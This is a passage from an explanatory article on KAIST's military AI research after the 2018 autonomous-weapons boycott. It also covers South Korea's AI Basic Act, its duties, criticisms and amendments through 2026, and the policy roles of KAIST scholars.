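There is no known record of an STP member commenting publicly on the boycott, advising either side or writing about it afterwards, though someone may have given advice in private. The lack of public comment is still surprising, because Jeon works on robot policy and later co-wrote a paper on who is responsible for what a machine does, which was the subject of the dispute.

KAIST turned to its engineers instead. *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018) reports that by June 2018 it had set up an ethics subcommittee under the KAIST Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On 21 June the institute held a public forum called "Taming Artificial Intelligence" and invited Walsh, who spoke about the arguments for and against autonomous weapons. The other invited speakers listed by UnBias (2018), none of them from STP, were Arisa Ema from Tokyo, Ansgar Koene from Nottingham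 and Soo-young Lee of KAIST, who discussed what kind of ethics people should teach future AI.

Relations with Walsh recovered quickly, and he returned to KAIST in April 2019 for a panel on AI ethics. The boycott probably sped up the university's interest in the subject, but a KAIST research group on emotionally intelligent machines had been studying ethical and social questions since December 2016.

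### Military AI at KAIST since 2018

By November 2020 KAIST had its own AI ethics standard, according to *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, a news report on the government's draft guidelines. A general standard cannot replace a review procedure in which a committee examines each military project and can refuse it. KAIST does not appear to have published such a procedure, or any report on how it has applied its 2018 promise.

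KAIST's defence work grew after the boycott. In 2019 the university won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center under Yong-Man Ro, an electrical engineer, according to KAIST. Its partnership with Hanwha also continued. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's Graduate School of AI, as Ki-min Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2021 Hanwha promised 10 billion won for a space research centre at the university.

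Two developments in 2023 brought KAIST closer to the armed forces. In May the army moved its Research Center for Future & Innovation onto the campus, which KED Global (2023) described as the first time a South Korean military organisation had set up inside a civilian educational or research institution. In July Hanwha Aerospace opened an "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST to develop military unmanned vehicles that can navigate rough terrain without a map, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. This work is compatible with the promise, because a self-driving vehicle isn't an autonomous weapon unless it also chooses what to attack, though it does supply one of the parts such a weapon would need.

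The most direct discussion of the problem by a KAIST scholar came from another department. In 2024 Woojung Jon, a legal scholar at the Graduate School of Future Strategy, published a piece in the correspondence section of *Nature Electronics* on the scientific difficulties of governing military AI. The Asia Business Daily's *'Military AI Concerns' Professor Jeon Woo-jeong of KAIST, First Korean Legal Scholar*, which spells his name differently, summarises it. Jon argues that principles for military AI are hard to implement technically. He asks for research on how to keep meaningful human control when a force has only seconds to respond to an enemy's AI, on the risk of connecting AI to the control of nuclear weapons, and on AI that can explain its decisions without giving away military secrets.

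The need for speed could weaken the wording of 2018. A person who has two seconds to approve an attack that a computer recommends is formally in control but has no time to judge whether the computer is right. An army that insists on more time may lose to one that doesn't. Researchers can reduce this problem somewhat, for example by having people set strict limits on targets and areas beforehand, but those people must then decide before anyone knows what the weapon will encounter.

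KAIST's newest military projects go beyond vehicles and sensors. In July 2025 it was one of more than ten universities and companies that signed an agreement with Hanwha Systems to develop "sovereign AI" for defence, which South Korea could run without relying on foreign suppliers. In October 2026 the Ministry of National Defense opened the first of five planned defence AI centres, near Seoul. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, reports that KAIST will support the one in Daejeon, which will work on agentic AI, or systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Such a system might schedule repairs or plan an attack, and KAIST's 2018 promise gives little guidance on how much of the attack planning a person must do. South Korea's AI Basic Act won't settle this either, because it exempts AI that is solely for defence.

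## What part has the school played in Korean AI law and policy?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. KAIST professors have influenced the government's plans to amend it, but the best-documented influence came from outside STP. STP members have held posts close to AI policy, although their biographies mostly record advice on research, energy and foreign aid.

### The making of the AI Basic Act

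In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) traces the Act to a government strategy of December 2019. MSIT assigned the drafting to the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body it oversees, and members of the National Assembly introduced eleven bills. A merged bill passed a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the Assembly's term ended the next year. Citizens' groups and the National Human Rights Commission had objected to a clause under which the state would allow new AI first and regulate it later.

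The next Assembly merged nineteen bills, dropped the disputed clause, and changed the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI". The chair of the judiciary committee wanted to pass the law first and fix any gaps by amendment, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024.

Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks MSIT's own interests shaped the result. The ministry wanted a law soon, and one law for every industry gave it more authority than separate rules for medicine, finance and transport would have. The ministry's telecommunications side was in charge of AI, while a different vice minister handled science policy. This account is detailed but not neutral, since Park advised MSIT against the European Union's approach in 2021 and later helped draft proposals to change the Act.

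The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described the Act as combining national institutions for AI, support for industry and rules to make AI trustworthy. Much more of the text covers support for industry than regulation. The Act has 46 articles (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026), and six of them contain the main duties on businesses.

### What businesses have to do

The Act doesn't ban any use of AI. Businesses' duties depend on what they offer, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* sets them out in detail.

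| What the business offers | Main duties |
|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Check beforehand whether the system is high-impact; tell users; manage risks, plan how to explain results and provide human supervision; make an effort to assess effects on basic rights |
| Generative AI | Tell users beforehand; label the output, and clearly label anything people could mistake for real |
| Very large AI models | Find and reduce risks throughout the model's life; set up a risk management system; report on these measures |
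| AI from abroad, above certain thresholds | Appoint a representative in South Korea |

High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields, from drinking water and nuclear facilities to school assessment, lending and hiring. The government can add more by decree. According to the news site Digital Today, high-impact AI in transport currently includes self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above. The Act therefore covers the automated cars that Dasom Lee studies.

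Under the labelling rules, a logo or an on-screen notice can be enough while generated text or images stay inside a company's own service. Once users download or share them, the company needs a clearer label. If the output is a work of art, the label shouldn't spoil it.

For very large models, the enforcement decree sets a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps computers carry out during training. Digital Today reports that a model must also use cutting-edge technology and pose risks that could affect people's basic rights broadly and seriously. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold could still dispute whether it meets the last condition.

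South Korea's AI Safety Institute can test models but can't approve or stop a release. Its director explained this two years after the institute opened, in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Companies and the government decide what to do with its findings. The director also said that getting access to new models before release was still an unsolved problem, since companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something.

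The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. MSIT can impose it on a business that fails to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, doesn't appoint a required representative or disobeys a corrective order. A business that manages risks badly would therefore pay a fine only if it disobeyed such an order.

Even these fines did not start at once. MSIT had planned a guidance period before imposing any, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves but promised to suspend fines temporarily.

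### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a listed field, so the vendor must check whether the software is high-impact, and can ask MSIT if it is unsure. If the software is high-impact, the vendor must tell the retailer, manage the risks, make a plan for explaining the results and provide for human supervision.

The classification may depend on what the retailer's recruiter does. MSIT excludes systems from the high-impact category when a person intervenes in the final decision, reasoning that people can then control them. But if the software ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 50, the software has in effect rejected the other 950. Officials would have to find out how often recruiters look further down the list or overrule the ranking. KAIST's 2018 promise about "meaningful human control" of weapons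 has the same weakness.

The retailer itself probably has no duties under the Act. Sangchul Park finds that MSIT treats companies that deploy another firm's AI as "users", whom the vendor must protect. The law firm Shin & Kim advises that a business classified as a user has no obligations.

An applicant is in a weaker position. As an "affected person" under the Act, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. But the vendor only has to notify the retailer, so the applicant may never know to ask. Privacy law still applies and may help the applicant more than the AI Basic Act does.

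### Too broad or too weak?

Industry critics think the Act covers too much. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, praises the Act's support for industry but calls for major changes to its regulation. It argues that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. The complaint about the drafting is reasonable, but the definition creates few duties by itself, because a spreadsheet would also have to be used in a listed field and have serious effects on people.

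ITIF would also abolish compulsory labels and the computing threshold. It argues that watermarks are fragile and can give people a false sense of security. It also argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk, and wants the AI Safety Institute to test systems after their release instead. Testing would reveal more than a count of arithmetic operations, but the institute must first get access to a model. A developer knows how much computing it has used before any testing takes place.

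The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked MSIT in 2025 to clarify which duties belong to developers and which to the companies that deploy their systems. South Korean start-ups complained of the burden and admitted many were unprepared. The large domestic platforms had mixed feelings because they also stood to gain from support for industry.

Civil-society critics think the Act protects people too little. Four groups led their campaign: Minbyun (an association of progressive lawyers), the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted bans on some uses of AI, as in the European Union, but did not get them. The day after the Act took effect, they accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission took a similar position.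 It opposed any delay in enforcement in September 2025 and asked MSIT to strengthen the draft decree that December.

The hiring case supports both complaints to some extent. The vendor is responsible for a ranking whose use it doesn't control, and the rejected applicant gets no notice. Sangchul Park generally opposes European-style AI laws, but he agrees with the citizens' groups that the Act should protect everyone a system may affect. On this view, an applicant needs the law more than a business customer does, because the customer can protect itself through its contract with the vendor and the applicant has no such contract.

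### Amendments up to December 2026

The Assembly first amended the Act before it had taken effect. On 31 December 2025 it expanded the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, and required closer attention in impact assessments to people who are vulnerable to AI's effects. Further provisions took effect on 21 July 2026, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Public bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and the state must support vulnerable groups. Moonjung Choi studies these groups, though that doesn't show she influenced the amendment.

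In *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 이 (2026) reported in October that a training-data amendment to the AI Basic Act had passed. It will require organisations that build training data through government projects to make it available through AI Hub, a national site.

Members of the Assembly want much more. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendment bills they introduced in about six weeks that summer. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, and another would make businesses limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. The Progressive Party's Jeon Jong-deok proposed treating AI that assigns jobs or manages staff as high-impact, which would extend the Act's protection of job applicants to existing workers. All nine bills were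 still pending in August.

The government plans a new law for AI in defence and security, which the AI Basic Act doesn't cover. This is an exception to the National AI Strategy Committee's decision on 6 November that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The new law could set the limits on military research that KAIST's own promise left vague.

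### STP members and the debate over the Act

Sangchul Park names several academics who worked on changing the Act, and none of them is at STP. But this part of the article covers only law and computer science, so it can't show whether a sociologist or historian also gave evidence or wrote about the bills.

Choi had the closest institutional connection to the Act. According to KAIST, she became a non-executive director of NIA, the agency that MSIT had asked to draft it, in April 2023. She still held the post in July 2025. NIA later published practical guidelines for businesses on how to comply. A non-executive director normally oversees an agency's management and spending and may never comment on draft legislation. Choi also joined two months after the subcommittee had approved its merged bill, so her appointment is poor evidence that STP influenced the Act's wording.

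That July, she said publicly that South Korea's vision of itself as an "AI powerhouse" should go beyond technical progress to social capital and community values, through "people-centered AI". Her priorities here are closer to those of the citizens' groups than to ITIF's. But MSIT had been promoting "human-centred AI" in its ethics guidelines since 2020, so the phrase alone doesn't distinguish her position from the ministry's. She did not take a side in the dispute, for example by saying whether a job applicant should be notified of an AI ranking.

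### So Young Kim and research policy

So Young Kim has probably held more government posts than anyone else at STP. In March 2024 she became chair of a special committee on science and technology policy under the presidential National Integration Committee. She has also chaired a review of spent nuclear fuel policy, according to KAIST, and received an award from the science minister in 2024 for work on national strategic technology. An undated biography at GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with future science, also lists MSIT committees on research programme evaluation, the scientific workforce and the country's long-term vision for science.

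These committees deal with science policy, while the AI Basic Act came from the telecommunications side of the same ministry. A professor could regularly advise MSIT on research and have no part in the AI law. This division may help explain why STP, a school of science policy, isn't more visible in the Act's history.

Kim's research is still relevant to government spending on AI. She led a project for the National Research Foundation on choosing strategic areas of basic research, and another for the state planning institute KISTEP on measuring the social effects of public research programmes. South Korea's AI budget tripled from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) in 2026, according to ITIF. With spending growing that fast, officials need ways to tell whether it benefits the public. Neither of her biographies includes her view on how much of the research budget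 should go to AI.

So Young Kim also directed KAIST's Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, named after the buzzword of the AlphaGo years. The center employed its own researchers, including Kibae Kim, whom the World Economic Forum lists as a principal researcher. The directorship gave So Young Kim a base for work on emerging technologies in general. She has also advised the World Bank, the World Health Organization and other international bodies on the subject, but this record doesn't show how they used her advice.

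The clearest case of a government acting after her advice concerns a Kenyan university modelled on KAIST, not AI. Korea Eximbank, a state lender, paid for a feasibility study, which she carried out. The project then went ahead with a loan between the two governments, and she coordinated the project. The study was probably only one reason it went ahead, since Kenya also had to want the university and South Korea had to be willing to lend the money.

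### Kyung Ryul Park and Moonjung Choi abroad

Kyung Ryul Park directs KAIST's Global Center for Development and Strategy, which brings together research on technology, aid and sustainable development. He lists AI governance among his subjects. The centre's other staff work on topics such as innovation in Africa, aid to Latin America and human rights, so much of its expertise concerns countries other than South Korea. A poorer country may need guidance on AI that isn't in the AI Basic Act, such as how to regulate systems that foreign companies built and trained elsewhere.

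KAIST lists 18 experts at the centre, and only three, Kyung Ryul Park, So Young Kim and Seokkyun Woo, come from STP. Others are computer scientists, engineers, business professors and an international lawyer, Tae Jung Park of the Graduate School of Future Strategy, who also lists AI governance as a speciality.

In March 2023 STP announced that the interior minister had commended Kyung Ryul Park for helping with the 2022 congress of United Cities and Local Governments, a world association of local authorities. Because it was for help with an event, the award does not count as a policy success.

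Choi, then head of STP, joined an advisory board of the AI for Good Global Summit in July 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, held the summit in Geneva from 8 to 11 July. Choi was the only South Korean on the "Innovation for Social Good" board, where she was to evaluate the public benefit and social effects of AI uses from different countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Moonjung Choi of KAIST Appointed as Sole Korean Advisory Board Member*.

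She argued there that each society builds its own values into technology, so the same kind of AI can have different effects in different countries. An adviser with this view might notice that a care robot that works well in one welfare system would fail in another with fewer caregivers. But the summit is a forum for showing projects and exchanging ideas, and governments don't have to follow its advisers. Choi also chaired the Korea-OECD Digital Society Initiative, and in 2023 her laboratory produced a publication with the United Nations' regional commission for Asia and the Pacific.

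### KAIST's other advisers

Alice Oh of the School of Computing influenced AI law more directly than anyone at STP is known to have done. She chaired the global cooperation division of the National AI Strategy Committee. According to Sangchul Park, she also played a significant role in shaping item 34 of the government's AI Action Plan, which instructs MSIT to amend the AI Basic Act and its rules.

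A subcommittee of the Korean Association for AI and Law, which Sangchul Park chaired, drafted proposals for repairing the Act. According to Park, who helped write the draft, these served as a prototype for item 34 of the government's final plan, which was made public on 25 February 2026. One problem Park identifies is that the Act doesn't clearly separate developers from the companies that deploy their systems. In July 2026 the opposition politician Ahn Cheol-soo introduced a bill that would separate their labelling duties by requiring developers to add machine-readable marks and service providers to add labels for people. It isn't clear whether item 34 inspired the bill, which was still before the Assembly in August, so the law on that point had not yet changed.

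Byoungpil Kim, a KAIST specialist in data privacy and fairness who isn't on STP's faculty, has helped to write guidance that companies can use now. OECD's *Byoungpil Kim* says he played an important part in drafting the Financial Services Commission's guideline on fair AI in financial institutions and the Korean Copyright Commission's guidebook on generative AI. Guidelines are weaker than statutes, but a bank can follow one when designing a system to assess loans. Kim's work went into documents that public bodies issued, which is better evidence of influence than a seat on a committee.

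Juho Kim of the School of Computing joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2026, according to KAIST's *Juho Kim*. Kim researches AI systems that people can understand and direct. He is also one of the experts at Kyung Ryul Park's centre, so readers could easily mistake the UN appointment for an STP achievement.
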